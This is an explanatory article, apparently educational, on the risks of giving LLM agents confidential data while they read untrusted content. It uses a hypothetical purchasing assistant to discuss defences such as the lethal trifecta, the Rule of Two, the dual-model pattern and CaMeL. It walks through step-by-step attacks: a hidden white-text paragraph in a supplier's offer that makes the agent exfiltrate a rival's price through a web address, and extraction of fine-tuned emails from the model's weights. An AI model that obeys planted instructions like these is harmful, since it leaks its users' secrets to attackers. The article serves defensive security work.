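# Giving AI models confidential data when they also read untrusted input

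## How confidential data reaches a language model and how it can leak

A language model, the kind of program behind chat assistants, takes in text and computes, piece by piece, what text is likely to come next. Developers turn a model into an agent by giving it tools, such as a mailbox, a file store, a web browser or a program that runs code, and letting it call them one after another to complete a task. Agents are useful largely because they can work on private material, such as the mail they sort or the payslips they need to prepare a tax return. Most agents also read untrusted content, which is any text or image that someone the user doesn't trust can write or alter. A stranger who knows that an agent will read his message can write the message for the agent and try to make the agent hand over any data it can access. Other attackers target the model's training data. People disagree about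 when an organisation should accept this mixture of confidential data and outside input.

A hypothetical company gives its buyers a purchasing assistant, an agent that reads suppliers' offers, searches the archive of signed contracts, and opens web pages to check a specification or a supplier's background. Before deploying the assistant, the company trained the underlying model further on records of past negotiations so that its advice would reflect how the company bargains. The company therefore has secrets at risk in two places, the contracts in the archive and whatever the model retained from the negotiation records in its weights.

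### Data in the context and data in the weights

The contracts reach the model through its context, the text the model receives while it works. The context holds the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt), the user's request, earlier messages, and any files and tool results the software adds. When the session ends, the model itself is unchanged.

*Agents That Know Too Much* (Lahjouji and Colaco, 2026), a survey of privacy in agents, lists six kinds of store from which private data enters a context: databases, files, document collections, external tools, the agent's own memory, and messages from other agents. These stores differ in how well they restrict access. A database usually has rules about who may read which rows, but a file usually has none of its own, so an agent that can open it can read all of it. Document collections often use retrieval, in which software turns each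 passage into an embedding, a list of numbers that reflects its meaning, then finds the passages whose embeddings are closest to the question's and copies them into the context. Memory consists of notes that the agent writes in one session and reads in a later one, so it can reveal one user's information to another. Passwords and access keys are often kept in a settings file that a code-running agent can open, and anyone who obtains one can use it to enter other systems without the agent's help.

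The negotiation records are in the weights, the numbers that are set during training and determine the model's output. In pre-training, a developer trains the model on a very large body of text, much of it from the web. In fine-tuning, the developer or a customer trains it further on a smaller body of text chosen for a purpose. Both stages typically adjust the weights slightly to make the words that actually came next in the text more probable. Some passages affect the weights strongly enough that the model can reproduce them, although the weights don't store a copy of the whole text.

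The company has more control over data in the archive than over data in a model's weights. The archive can check each user's permissions, and an administrator can remove a contract from it at any time. Weights can't have permissions for single documents, because everyone who queries the model uses the same weights. There is also no simple way to delete a record from them. Researchers have developed "unlearning" methods that try to remove particular knowledge after training, but a taxonomy of attacks on machine learning from NIST, the US standards institute, cites attacks that recover the supposedly unlearned data (NIST, 2025).

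### One sequence of tokens

Before a model processes its context, software splits the text into tokens (words or fragments of words) and joins them in a single sequence. That sequence includes the system prompt, the buyer's question and the supplier's offer. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, traces the risk of leaks to this step. Models are useful because they follow instructions written in ordinary language, but they cannot reliably rank those instructions by where they came from.

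Willison, a software developer, coined the name "prompt injection" for the resulting attack in September 2022, though he did not discover the flaw. He named it after SQL injection, an old attack on websites that carelessly paste visitors' input into database queries. Visitors who type SQL, a language for querying databases, can then run their own commands on the database. NIST draws the same parallel, noting that data and instructions share a channel in both cases.

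Prompt injection and SQL injection have a similar cause, but the fix for SQL injection does not work for language models. Web developers largely solved SQL injection with parameterised queries, which pass the visitor's text to the database separately from the command, so the database never executes it. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, a December 2025 post from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C argues that language models cannot make this separation, because inside the model "there is only ever 'next token'". He thinks it quite possible that no one will ever fully fix the flaw. In *Please Don't Kill My Vibe*, Summers, Mohammed and Wu (2025) give the example of a merchant who puts an instruction to delete a table of users into the product description for a matcha tea. A database stores the instruction harmlessly, but an agent that reads the description to summarise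 the shop's products may carry it out.

Developers add tags to the sequence to show where the user's message begins and where a tool's output ends, and they train the model to give the user's message more weight than the tool's output. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) measures how far these tags register inside the model. The researchers wrapped identical passages of web text in different tags and trained a classifier to identify the tag from the model's internal activations alone. Since the passages were the same, the classifier could learn only the effect of the tags. They then applied it to a short conversation about gardening that a small open-weight model had processed. Passages in the style of the model's own reasoning scored 85 percent as reasoning under the correct tags, 83 percent with all tags removed, and 85 percent with the user's tags around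 the whole conversation. Only the developer controls the tags, but style affected the model's internal state more, and anyone can imitate it.

Ye and colleagues also compared the same measurement with leaks in 1,000 attempts to make agents send private data out. The attack succeeded in 2 percent of cases where the classifier measured the least confusion about the source of the planted text, and in 70 percent where it measured the most. This is a correlation, though a strong one, and the classifier took its measurement before the model wrote anything.

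Models don't obey every command they read. In another of their tests, most of the models obeyed a plain fake command hidden in a web page in 0 to 2 percent of attempts. But because models lack a firm boundary between instructions and data, this resistance is a tendency that training can strengthen and attackers can try to get around, rather than a guarantee like the one a parameterised query gives.

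It is less clear than David C suggests that language models must always lack a mechanism for separating instructions from data. *Can LLMs Separate Instructions From Data?* (2024) tested nine models and found that none had a dedicated mechanism for this. Rewording the prompt and fine-tuning the models either failed to separate the two reliably or made the models less useful. *ASIDE* (2025) proposed a mechanism that rotates the embeddings of all data tokens, so that each token's embedding shows whether it is data or an instruction. Models with this change separated the two better, even without special safety training. The separation is still a matter of degree, however, and someone has to decide which texts count as data. For example, a supplier's offer is normally data, but its ordering steps become instructions when a buyer forwards it with the words "please follow the ordering steps on page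 two".

### The confused deputy

A hostile offer is dangerous because of the authority held by the agent that reads it. Without that authority, the model could only write odd things, which would be a nuisance. Computer security named this problem decades before language models. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) tells a "nearly true" story from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. A compiler, the program that turns source code into something a machine can run, kept usage statistics in a system directory, so the operators gave it permission to write to files there. That directory also held the company's billing records. The compiler let users name a file to receive debugging output, and one user named the billing file. The operating system checked the compiler's permission, which covered that file, and let the compiler overwrite the billing records.

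That user had no right to access the file, but the compiler did. Hardy concluded that the compiler ran "with authority stemming from two sources", its operators and whoever had started it, and couldn't specify which authority it was using for which file. He pointed out that banning output to the system directory would block people with legitimate reasons to write there, and that a list of sensitive files would need updating indefinitely. The operators added a command that let the compiler switch between its two authorities, but soon encountered programs that needed more than two. Hardy instead proposed capabilities, which are references that each identify a file and carry permission to use it. A user who wants debugging output must then give the compiler a capability for the output file, and an ordinary user has none for the billing file.

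The purchasing assistant is a deputy of this kind because it acts for the buyer with the company's credentials. A supplier is only entitled to submit an offer, but if a sentence in the offer causes the assistant to search the contract archive, the archive returns results because the assistant's credentials are valid. Lahjouji and Colaco add that agents often have broader permissions than any single task requires, so a misdirected agent can reach more.

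The compiler's own code could be trusted; it mixed up two authorities over a file name, and a better operating system could keep them apart. The agent is worse off in this respect, because a hostile offer can change what it is trying to do. David C therefore calls language models "inherently confusable" deputies, and repeats a design rule from an exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista: while a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to those of that party. Taken literally, the rule would end the purchasing assistant's access to the archive as soon as it opened an offer.

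### Four attacks

Security writers disagree about what counts as prompt injection. NIST distinguishes direct attacks, in which the attacker is the system's main user, from indirect prompt injection, in which the attacker is a third party, but it also counts some direct attacks as prompt injection. Willison (2024) objected to that broader usage in a post on the difference between prompt injection and jailbreaking. His narrower usage is better for discussing confidential data because the two attacks have different victims.

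In prompt injection, a third party plants instructions in content that the model will read, so that the model acts for the attacker instead of the user. The attacker may never log in to anything, but must be able to write something the agent will open. To get data back, the attacker also needs an outward channel, which is an action by the agent whose effects the attacker can observe, such as an email or a web request. Moving private data out through such a channel is called exfiltration. The person harmed is often the user.

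In jailbreaking, the user is the attacker and words a prompt so that the model breaks rules its developer trained into it, usually to get a forbidden answer such as a recipe for a weapon. Willison complains that developers who confuse jailbreaking with prompt injection dismiss prompt injection as a way of embarrassing the model's vendor, and leave their own users exposed. Users can also try to extract confidential text when the context contains material meant only for the model. NIST reports that a small set of fixed queries extracted more than 60 percent of hidden prompts from certain models, and that a user can sometimes ask for and get full database rows that the model was only supposed to summarise. A supplier using the same system would gain from this, but a buyer who is already allowed to read every contract would not.

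Planted text and a jailbreak can use identical wording, but the attacks differ in who carries them out and what that person can access.

In training-data extraction, an attacker gets a model to reproduce text from its training data exactly or almost exactly. In model inversion, an attacker infers hidden inputs or private attributes from a model's outputs, internal representations or gradients (the correction signals that training computes).

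| Attack | Who attacks | What the attacker can touch | What the attacker obtains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | A third party, such as a supplier | Content the agent will read | Data within the agent's reach, through an outward channel |
| Jailbreaking | The person using the model | The prompt | Answers the developer trained the model to refuse; hidden text in the context |
| Training-data extraction | Anyone who can query the model or holds its weights | Prompts, sometimes the weights | Passages of training text |
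| Model inversion | Anyone who can observe outputs, representations or gradients | Those numbers, sometimes the prompts behind them | A reconstructed input or a private attribute |

A related attack, membership inference, reveals only whether a particular record was in the training data. That can itself be confidential, since a supplier might pay to know whether the company has ever negotiated with a certain rival. Attackers also use membership inference in extraction, to separate passages a model has memorised from those it has made up. Lahjouji and Colaco describe versions aimed at document collections, where ordinary-looking questions reveal whether a given document is in the store. They also note that attackers can turn stored embeddings back into text. A retrieval index built over the contract archive is therefore a confidential copy of the contracts.

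### Two leaks, step by step

A leak from the context could run as follows.

1. A supplier sends in an offer. Besides the prices, the document contains a paragraph in white type on a white page, which a buyer will overlook and text-reading software will pick up. It tells any assistant to find out what the company pays a named competitor and to open a certain web page with that figure in the address.
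2. A buyer asks the assistant to compare this week's offers. The software puts the system prompt, the request and the text of all the offers into the context, hidden paragraph included.
3. The model calls the archive search. The archive accepts the assistant's credentials and returns the competitor's contract. A buyer might well have wanted the same search, so the request looks ordinary.
4. The model calls the browser with an address that includes the competitor's unit price. The supplier runs the server at that address and reads the price in its log.
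5. The model writes the comparison, and the buyer gets a sound and useful table.

The attack can fail at the third or fourth step if the model ignores the paragraph. If it succeeds, nothing in the table reveals it, and a filter that checks the assistant's answers for secrets finds none. Lahjouji and Colaco therefore treat privacy in agents as a property of the whole run, including queries, tool calls and notes, whereas a chatbot's operator could hope to guard only the final answer.

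Closing the browser would not be enough either, because loading an image or offering the user a link to click can also carry data out, as Willison points out. He advises against ever combining private data, untrusted content and outward communication in one agent. He gives the real example of a connector for GitHub, a site where programmers keep their code. The connector let an agent read private code and public bug reports, which anyone can file, and publish proposed changes. A hostile bug report could therefore lead the agent to copy private material into a public proposal. By his account, vendors fixed nearly all the leaks of this type that researchers had reported in their products, usually by blocking the specific route the data took. A user who connects tools from several makers has no vendor to fix such leaks.

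A model can leak data from its weights without using any tools. Suppose the company later puts its fine-tuned model behind a help page where suppliers can ask about invoicing and delivery terms. It first disconnects the model from the archive and the browser, and considers the page safe. A sales manager at one supplier remembers the stock phrase that the company's buyers use to open their final-round emails. He types it in, adds the name of a rival, and asks the model to continue. Fine-tuning raised the probability of the words that followed that phrase in the real emails. If that effect is strong enough, the most likely continuation is an actual email to the rival, including the discount. If the model refuses to discuss other suppliers, the sales manager needs to jailbreak it first.

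NIST says that a model given the verbatim opening of a text can complete it with sensitive details, and that extraction works better the more the attacker already knows. It also warns that models may attribute such details to the wrong person. The sales manager's figure is therefore less reliable than the one the supplier received in the first case, which came from the current contract. It may be an old price, another firm's price or an invention. The leak is also harder for the company to detect or prevent, because its logs show a supplier who wanted help with an email, and it had no access rule that could have stopped him. It can filter the model's answers, take the model offline, or train another without the records.

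### The two decisions in dispute

The first decision is what an agent may read while it handles untrusted content. Under the strictest policy, the purchasing assistant cannot read the archive while an offer is in its context. This prevents it from comparing new offers with existing contracts, which is much of the reason for having the assistant. More permissive policies let it read the archive and rely on ordinary code to limit where the contents can go, or on the model's training to resist planted instructions.

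The second is what a developer may train a model on if untrusted users will query it. The company could have left the negotiation records out of fine-tuning and stored them in the archive, where the model could look them up when a buyer needed them. Access rules would then apply to each record, and the supplier help page could not leak them. But the archive is also the only place from which a hidden paragraph in an offer could get the assistant to fetch them.

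## The case for keeping private data, untrusted content and outward channels apart

The strictest policy on the first decision is that no agent should have private data, untrusted content and an outward channel in the same session. Willison named this combination the "lethal trifecta" in June 2025. A theft needs all three, so removing any one prevents it even if planted text fools the model. A company can follow this policy without predicting how its model will respond to hostile text, because an engineer can check which tools the agent can call by reading the configuration.

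### Why stopping 99 percent of attacks is not enough

The alternative is to leave all three parts in place and get better at spotting attacks. Vendors sell filters called guardrails, often claiming they catch 95 percent of attacks. Willison calls that "very much a failing grade" by the standards of web security, and in September 2025 he said the same of 99 percent. He argues that if one attack in a hundred gets through, attackers will keep looking until they find it.

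Suppose a filter stops each hostile offer with a probability of 99 percent, independently of the others. A supplier who sends 100 differently worded offers has a 63 percent chance of getting at least one through (1 − 0.99^100), and with 500 offers the chance is above 99 percent. Real attempts aren't independent, because a supplier who finds wording that works can reuse it, which makes matters worse for the company. But a long run of failures may also give him away. David C, of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, recommends logging inputs, outputs and tool calls to catch such failures, since attackers usually have to refine an attack before it works.

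Willison made the 99 percent argument in reply to an article in *The Economist* that held up Victorian engineers as a model for AI developers, because they overbuilt when they couldn't trust the quality of their iron. He mostly agrees that software built on language models needs tolerances and redundancy, since the models don't behave the same way every time. But he rejects the approach for security because attackers deliberately look for the weakest point. His argument weakens as defences get closer to stopping every attack. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported in August 2026 that none of 720 attempts had succeeded in a test it commissioned, but Willison wants more independent confirmation before he relies on that result.

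David C gives similar advice because he sees no equivalent of parameterised queries for language models. He tells organisations to treat prompt injection as a risk that no precaution fully removes, and to limit the damage it can do. They should plan for the worst an attacker could do with direct access to the agent's tools. For the purchasing assistant, that means imagining a supplier who can use both the archive search and the browser.

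He therefore puts deterministic controls, meaning limits that ordinary code enforces, ahead of attempts to keep hostile text away from the model. Lists of forbidden phrases are a poor defence because an attacker can reword an instruction endlessly. He recommends marking external text as data because it makes attacks harder, but he warns buyers about any product whose maker claims to "stop" prompt injection. If an organisation can't tolerate the remaining risk, the task may not be a good use of a language model. He also expects a wave of attacks similar to SQL injection if developers build language models into most applications without planning for prompt injection. SQL injection attacks peaked around 2010, when many websites already depended on SQL and few had protected themselves, and safer defaults came only after a decade of breaches.

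### The Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns the trifecta into a rule for developers. Until research produces a reliable way to detect and refuse prompt injection, Meta wants an agent to have no more than two of these properties in one session:

- **A:** it can process untrustworthy inputs.
- **B:** it can access sensitive systems or private data.
- **C:** it can change state or communicate externally.

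A new session begins when the agent starts again with an empty context, so text from a hostile document no longer affects it.

Changing state means altering something outside the conversation, for example by placing an order or deleting a message. The trifecta omits this because it covers only data theft. Willison (2025), in *New prompt injection papers*, called that its one problem and welcomed Meta's addition of state changes. Instructions in an offer could make the purchasing assistant order ten thousand brackets, or mark a competitor as unreliable in the supplier register, without sending anyone a secret. An agent that could do this but had no outward channel would be acceptable under Willison's original list.

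Meta says an agent must not run on its own if its task needs all three properties and the developer can't divide the task between sessions. At a minimum, a person has to approve the agent's actions, or the developer needs another reliable way to validate them. Meta's example is an email assistant that receives a spam message telling it to collect the user's private mail and forward it to the attacker. The developer can let the assistant read mail only from trusted senders, deny it access to the real inbox, or require a person to check any draft addressed to an untrusted recipient before it is sent.

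Human approval is the weakest part of the rule. Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, warn that tired reviewers approve unsafe actions, and that even an alert reviewer can miss data hidden in an email's non-printing characters. OpenAI's guide *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) adds that approving each outgoing message does not undo the agent's reading of sensitive records or stop the data from leaving by another permitted route. In a test that Anthropic published in August 2026, 1,053 paid testers worked with a coding agent that asked for permission to act. Partway through, the experimenters replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6 percent of the testers refused it. Anthropic had an interest in this result because it was arguing for automatic checks in place of human ones, but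 Willison also thinks that people stop paying attention when they must click "OK" every few steps. Someone who approves requests less often, such as a buyer with two purchase orders a day, would probably do better.

In its diagram of the rule, Meta labelled the combination of untrusted input and changing state as safe. Willison later objected in a comment that this pair can do harm even when the agent has no private data. For instance, an agent that fills in web forms for its user could follow a hostile page's instructions about what to submit. The rule works better as a minimum requirement. Meta itself claims only that it prevents the most severe consequences of prompt injection, and says that designs that satisfy it can still fail.

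### What each removal costs the purchasing assistant

The purchasing assistant has all three parts of the trifecta and all three of Meta's properties. The company could remove the untrusted content, as Meta's email assistant does by reading only messages from trusted people such as close friends. But the company can't trust its suppliers in the same way, because even one it has bought from for twenty years would like to know what a competitor charges. The assistant would have to stop reading offers, and an employee would have to type the prices into a form. The assistant could then search the company's own contracts safely, but do little else.

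Removing the private data limits the assistant about as much. Without the archive, it can still summarise offers and look up suppliers, but it can't tell the buyer whether a price beats the one the company already pays. Disconnecting the archive also isn't enough to remove the data. The model was fine-tuned on the negotiation records and its weights may still hold details from them, so the company would need a model without that fine-tuning. The buyer would also have to keep secrets out of his requests, since "find someone cheaper than our current 4.10 a piece" puts a contract price into the context.

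Under the third option, the assistant keeps the offers and the archive but loses the browser. It can still compare the two, which is its main job. The buyer has to check specifications and suppliers' backgrounds himself, or the company can supply saved copies of the pages he is likely to need. The software that displays the answers must also not load images from outside addresses or show links that the model wrote. These measures satisfy Willison's rule, but Meta's also requires the company to stop the assistant from placing orders or editing records without a person's approval.

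A hostile offer could still mislead the assistant under this third option, for example by making it recommend the wrong supplier. It could also make the assistant include a competitor's price in a draft reply, perhaps in invisible characters, and the buyer would then leak the price by sending the draft.

The company can recover some of what it gave up by doing the work in stages. Meta says an agent can safely change which two properties it has within a session, and gives the example of one that first uses the internet, then switches permanently to internal systems with its communications disabled. The purchasing assistant could first research suppliers on the web without access to the archive. The software would then shut off the browser before opening the archive. Any planted instruction from the web would still be in the context, but the assistant would have no way to send the contracts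 out. The switch must be permanent because an agent that goes back online after reading the contracts has all three properties again.

### Designs that separate the three inside one system

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues think that general-purpose agents built on current language models are unlikely to get reliable guarantees against prompt injection. They look instead at agents for particular jobs, where a developer can give up flexibility for security. Their guiding principle is that once an agent has read untrusted input, that input must not be able to trigger an action with harmful side effects. They describe six design patterns that apply this principle by separating untrusted text from the agent's choice of actions.

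In the plan-then-execute pattern, the model commits to a list of tool calls before it reads anything untrusted. Suppose a buyer asks the assistant to compare this week's bracket offers with the current contracts. The model plans to read the offers, fetch the bracket contracts and write the comparison. Ordinary software then carries out only those steps. If an offer contains a hidden instruction to open a web page, the software won't open it because the plan contains no call to the browser.

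A fixed plan protects the choice of actions but not all of the data used in them. In an example from the paper, a user tells an assistant to send the day's schedule to his boss. A hostile calendar entry can't add a second email or change the recipient, but it can rewrite the message. The risk is greater when the planned tools are powerful. An assistant whose plan is only to find and move files could still copy sensitive ones to a public network drive. Planning ahead is also hard when the right second step depends on the result of the first.

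In the code-then-execute pattern, the model writes a short program in advance instead of the list. The program can handle more complicated tasks and can call other models to process untrusted text. Some researchers also label the data so that the program can check where each piece may go. Without such checks, a hostile calendar entry can still alter the email to the boss.

In the dual-model pattern, which Willison proposed in 2023, a privileged model plans the work and calls the tools but never receives untrusted text. A quarantined model reads that text but has no tools. Its answer goes into a variable, which the privileged model can refer to by name without reading its contents. For example, the privileged model might request an email to the address in the variable. The orchestrator, which is ordinary software, inserts the address when it makes the call.

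The quarantined model can still follow injected instructions, so the company has to be careful about what else that model reads. If it reads both an offer and the contracts and then drafts a reply to the supplier, the hidden paragraph can make it include a competitor's price. The privileged model will then have the draft sent without reading it. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues identify this weakness in their own email example.

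Map-reduce is probably the best fit for comparing offers. The software gives each offer to a separate copy of the model, which has no tools and can fill in only a few fixed fields, such as unit price, minimum order and delivery time in days. Ordinary code checks that each value is a number. Plain code or another model then compares the numbers with the contracts. A dishonest supplier can still misstate his own price, as he could in any offer, but he can't influence how the assistant reads the other offers. Any model that sees the contracts reads none of the suppliers' prose, so the company could give it an outward channel with much less risk.

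This means the company loses any information that doesn't fit into the fields. If a supplier offers a low price but voids the warranty on page six, the comparison will show the price but not the warranty term. In the paper's related example of an assistant that summarizes product reviews, users have to think of the relevant categories in advance, and may miss some if they don't know the product.

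The last two patterns would suit the company's help page for suppliers better than its purchasing assistant. An action selector lets the model respond to a question by choosing one of several approved actions, such as showing the invoicing instructions, and never feeds the result back to the model. Context minimisation removes the user's message once the system has turned it into a query, so the message can't affect how the model words the answer.

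The paper applies these patterns to ten applications, but it argues from the design of each system and doesn't measure how many tasks an agent completes or how many attacks fail. Without those measurements, its claims about security are easier to accept than its claims about usefulness. Anyone can verify that a model without a browser can't open a web page, but only a trial would show how often a fixed plan is good enough for a real buyer.

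### Lockdown Mode

OpenAI has built an optional ChatGPT setting, Lockdown Mode, on the same idea. It restricts the outward channels but still lets ChatGPT access the user's private data and most untrusted content. *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) announced the setting in February for organisations on OpenAI's enterprise, education and healthcare plans, and OpenAI began extending it to personal and small business accounts in June.

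According to OpenAI's help page *Lockdown Mode*, the setting turns off agent mode, in which ChatGPT carries out tasks on websites, and deep research, in which it reads many pages to write a report. ChatGPT can't download files for analysis, but it can still work on files the user uploads. Code written in Canvas, an editing window inside ChatGPT, can't access the network. ChatGPT may not show images in ordinary answers or fetch them from the web. On personal and small business accounts, Lockdown Mode also blocks live connections to outside services, and changes ChatGPT would make in those services, if they conflict with its protections.

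Web browsing continues, but only with cached copies of pages that OpenAI already holds. No live request leaves OpenAI's network, so a supplier who hoped to find a contract price in his server's log would receive nothing. The user may get old pages or none, which is a real loss for a buyer checking today's steel price.

OpenAI says Lockdown Mode doesn't keep planted instructions out of the context. They can still arrive in a cached page or an uploaded file and cause a wrong answer. OpenAI also doesn't guarantee that data can't leave, since enabled apps, unforeseen combinations of features and new techniques may still let it out. The setting doesn't affect network access in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. It also doesn't change ChatGPT's memory, the user's ability to share a conversation, or whether OpenAI may use conversations to improve its models.

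In managed workspaces, Lockdown Mode doesn't automatically turn off every app, so organisations have to make more of the decisions themselves. OpenAI advises administrators against enabling any app they don't trust, and against letting even a trusted app make changes if an attacker might see the result. Reading from a trusted app is less likely to leak data, but it gives ChatGPT data that an attacker may want. The purchasing company could therefore let ChatGPT read the contract archive but not post to a portal that suppliers can see.

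In February, OpenAI said Lockdown Mode was for a small set of highly security-conscious people, such as executives and security teams at prominent organisations, and that most users didn't need it. The help page now says it is suitable for people and organisations that handle sensitive data, a much larger group. OpenAI has also changed how it describes the threat. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's new Lockdown Mode lets you disable web access and more* quoted an earlier version of the page, which said that prompt injection "is not currently a major risk". The later version drops that sentence and calls prompt injection a known security risk for systems that process untrusted content.

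Willison (2026), in *OpenAI Help*, praised Lockdown Mode because its restrictions don't depend on a model that an attacker could also fool. He also concluded that if ChatGPT needs Lockdown Mode to block a determined attempt at data theft, its default settings can't offer robust protection. OpenAI might answer that its other defences are adequate for ordinary users, but it labels some network features "Elevated Risk" because the industry hasn't fully dealt with their dangers. On personal and small business accounts, users can turn Lockdown Mode off for a single chat, and they are most likely to do so when a task needs both their private data and the live web.

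### Whether useful agents can do without one of the three

Critics of separation can point out that many of the most useful agents need all three. An email assistant has to read messages from strangers, look up answers in the user's mail and send replies. A coding agent works on private code, reads public documentation and downloads packages. Meta concedes that some sought-after uses will be hard to fit into its rule, especially background agents, where stopping for human approval would be disruptive or ineffective. Willison has written that he gets enormous value from running coding agents with as few restrictions as possible, even though the risks worry him deeply.

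He replies that cutting outward channels usually sacrifices less usefulness than cutting either of the other two. Users seldom need an agent that can contact any address. The email assistant can send freely to colleagues and hold messages to strangers for approval. Meta's version of a travel assistant reads the web and knows the user's private details, but it may open only addresses that trusted sources have returned, not ones it has constructed itself, and a person confirms each booking. These agents keep most of their value because they mostly read and draft, and a person or code can check the few outward steps they take.

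The reply is convincing for the purchasing assistant, because the buyer wants a comparison and can read it without any message leaving the company. It is less convincing for an agent whose job is to act on the outside world. OpenAI could preserve browsing by serving saved pages, but it found no similar substitute for agent mode and turned it off. According to the February announcement, OpenAI disables features entirely when it can't give strong deterministic guarantees for them. A company that wants an agent to negotiate with suppliers by email all day can't cut the channel, and hiring people to approve every message would use up much of the time the agent was meant to save. Cutting a channel also leaves open any route that nobody has thought to close.

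## The case for letting code outside the model decide where data may go

Some researchers would let an agent have private data, untrusted content and ways to send data out, provided that ordinary code checks each action the agent attempts. The code must check where the data came from and who would receive it, and block any action that breaks a rule. Malicious instructions in an offer may still fool the model, but the code doesn't follow them. If this works, a company could have an agent that reads offers, looks up contracts and writes to suppliers on its own, which the strictest policy forbids.

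Computer scientists call the method information-flow control, and they developed it for ordinary software decades before language models existed.

### Labels and how they combine

Dorothy Denning set out the standard model in *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow* (1976). *Reconciling Shannon and Scott with a Lattice of Computable Information* (2022) says her labels generalise military clearance levels. Clearances rank documents on one scale, from public to top secret. Denning's model also allows labels that aren't ranked against each other, such as "sales staff only" and "engineers only".

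The model needs a finite set of labels and an order that determines which way data may flow. As *Information-flow Interfaces and Security Lattices* (2024) sets out, one label must be the lowest, for public data, and any two labels must have a join. The join is the least restrictive label that is still at least as restrictive as both. Data may flow to an equally or more restrictive label, but never to a less restrictive one. If a program computes z from x and y, then

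label(z) = label(x) ⊔ label(y),

where ⊔ stands for the join.

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, by Costa, Köpf and colleagues at Microsoft (2025), applies this model to agents by giving each piece of data two labels. The confidentiality label lists who may read the data, and when two pieces are combined, only people on both lists may read the result. If Ann, Ben and Cara may read one document, and Ben, Cara and Dev may read another, only Ben and Cara may read a summary of both. The integrity label marks data as trusted or untrusted, and a mixture is untrusted if any part of it is.

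Before each message leaves, code can then check that every recipient is on the message's list of readers and that no untrusted text influenced the decision to send it. Costa and colleagues note that the check on readers alone doesn't stop prompt injection, because hostile text can still trigger an email. But the recipient can get only data he was already entitled to read. The check on the decision alone would let the buyer send a secret to anyone he names, on the assumption that he meant to. Requiring both checks gives a company the strongest protection.

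### One email from the purchasing assistant

Suppose two suppliers, Alder and Birch, sell brackets to the company. A buyer tells the assistant to answer Alder's latest offer and ask for a discount. The offer contains a hidden instruction for any assistant to mention Birch's price in its reply. The software has labelled the three relevant texts as follows.

| Text | Who may read it | Integrity |
|---|---|---|
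| The buyer's request | Anyone | Trusted |
| Alder's offer | The company and Alder | Untrusted |
| Birch's contract | The company and Birch | Trusted |

If the assistant obeys the hidden paragraph, it fetches Birch's contract and writes a draft based on all three texts. Only the company appears on every list, so Alder may not read the draft and the code blocks the email. The draft's label depends on what the model read, not on what it wrote, so the code doesn't have to recognise the hidden paragraph or find the price in the draft. It would also block a draft that gave the price in words or in invisible characters.

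Now suppose the assistant ignores the paragraph and never opens Birch's contract. Alder may read everything used to write the draft, so the email passes the check on readers. It also passes the other check, and goes out, if the software fixed the action and the recipient before any model opened the offer. But if the model read the offer before it chose to send an email, untrusted text may have influenced the choice, so the code blocks an email that the buyer asked for.

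The recipient's address needs a label too. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) works through a case where a model extracts an address from an untrusted email, and the address stays untrusted wherever the program uses it. The company should therefore take Alder's address from its own supplier register.

The label on the buyer's request is a weak point, because Costa and colleagues treat a user's messages as trusted and public unless the developer chooses another label. Under that default, if the buyer types "Birch charges us 4.10", the price in that message is treated as public, even though it is protected in the archive.

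### Labels that spread until nothing can leave

In an ordinary program, software can follow each value from one line to the next. It can't do this reliably inside a language model, where any word in the context may affect any word of the output, so the safe assumption is that every output depends on the whole context. Under that assumption, once the model reads an untrusted offer, all its later decisions are untrusted, and once it reads a confidential contract, all its later messages are confidential. In normal use, the assistant would soon be unable to write to anyone outside the company.

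Costa and colleagues measured this effect on AgentDojo, a 2024 benchmark with 97 tasks that simulate office work, travel planning, banking and the messaging service Slack. AgentDojo also plants hostile instructions in the material the agent reads. With no attack under way, an ordinary agent running on OpenAI's GPT-4o completed 98.8 percent of the banking tasks and 93.3 percent of the Slack tasks. With labels and checks added, those rates fell to 37.5 and 20.0 percent.

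One remedy is to find the passages that influenced an answer, regenerate it from those passages alone, and combine only their labels. Most designs instead keep untrusted text away from the model that chooses actions, as in Willison's dual-model pattern.

### CaMeL

Debenedetti and colleagues published the best-known of these designs, CaMeL, in 2025. It combines the dual-model pattern with a program written in advance and adds labels, which its designers call capabilities. *CaMeLoT* (2026), a proposal to extend CaMeL, describes how the parts work together. The steps for the email to Alder would be as follows.

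1. The planning model receives the buyer's request and a description of the tools, but no untrusted text. It writes a short program in a restricted form of Python. The program fetches the offer, gets the price and quantity from it, looks up Alder's address in the register, fills in a reply and sends it.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and makes the tool calls.
3. When the program needs a figure from the offer, the interpreter passes the offer to a quarantined model, which has no tools.
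4. The interpreter stores the model's answer in a variable, with tags that record where it came from and who may read it.
5. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy, a Python function that examines the tags and allows or refuses the call.

The hidden paragraph reaches only the quarantined model. It can change the price or quantity in the variable, but it can't add a line to the program or send a message to the planning model. *The LLMbda Calculus* expresses a CaMeL-style agent in a small formal language and backs it with a noninterference theorem, which guarantees that changing data under one label can't affect any result the rules keep separate from it. Such a proof covers only the design, so a company could still implement it badly or write the wrong policies.

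The planning model writes code to process a tool's output before it can see that output, so it needs a description of the output's format in advance. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), which extends CaMeL to groups of agents, reports that the tool descriptions in AgentDojo leave this information out. An ordinary agent can work without it because it reads the output before deciding how to process it. CaMeL performed reasonably well only after the researchers added a full description of every tool's output, though they regard this as a modest, one-time job.

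Documentation doesn't help when the untrusted text contains the steps of the task. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) explains that a plan can include conditions and loops, so the assistant could ask for a discount only if the offer exceeds the current price. But if a buyer forwards an offer and writes "please follow the ordering steps on page two", the planning model can't write the program without reading page two, and letting it read that page would remove the isolation that makes CaMeL secure.

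CaMeL completed nearly as many AgentDojo tasks under attack as an undefended agent, 77 percent against 84 percent, according to *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026). None of the attacks it was designed to stop succeeded. It needed about 2.8 times as many input tokens and 2.7 times as many output tokens, so it would cost more to run.

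### FIDES

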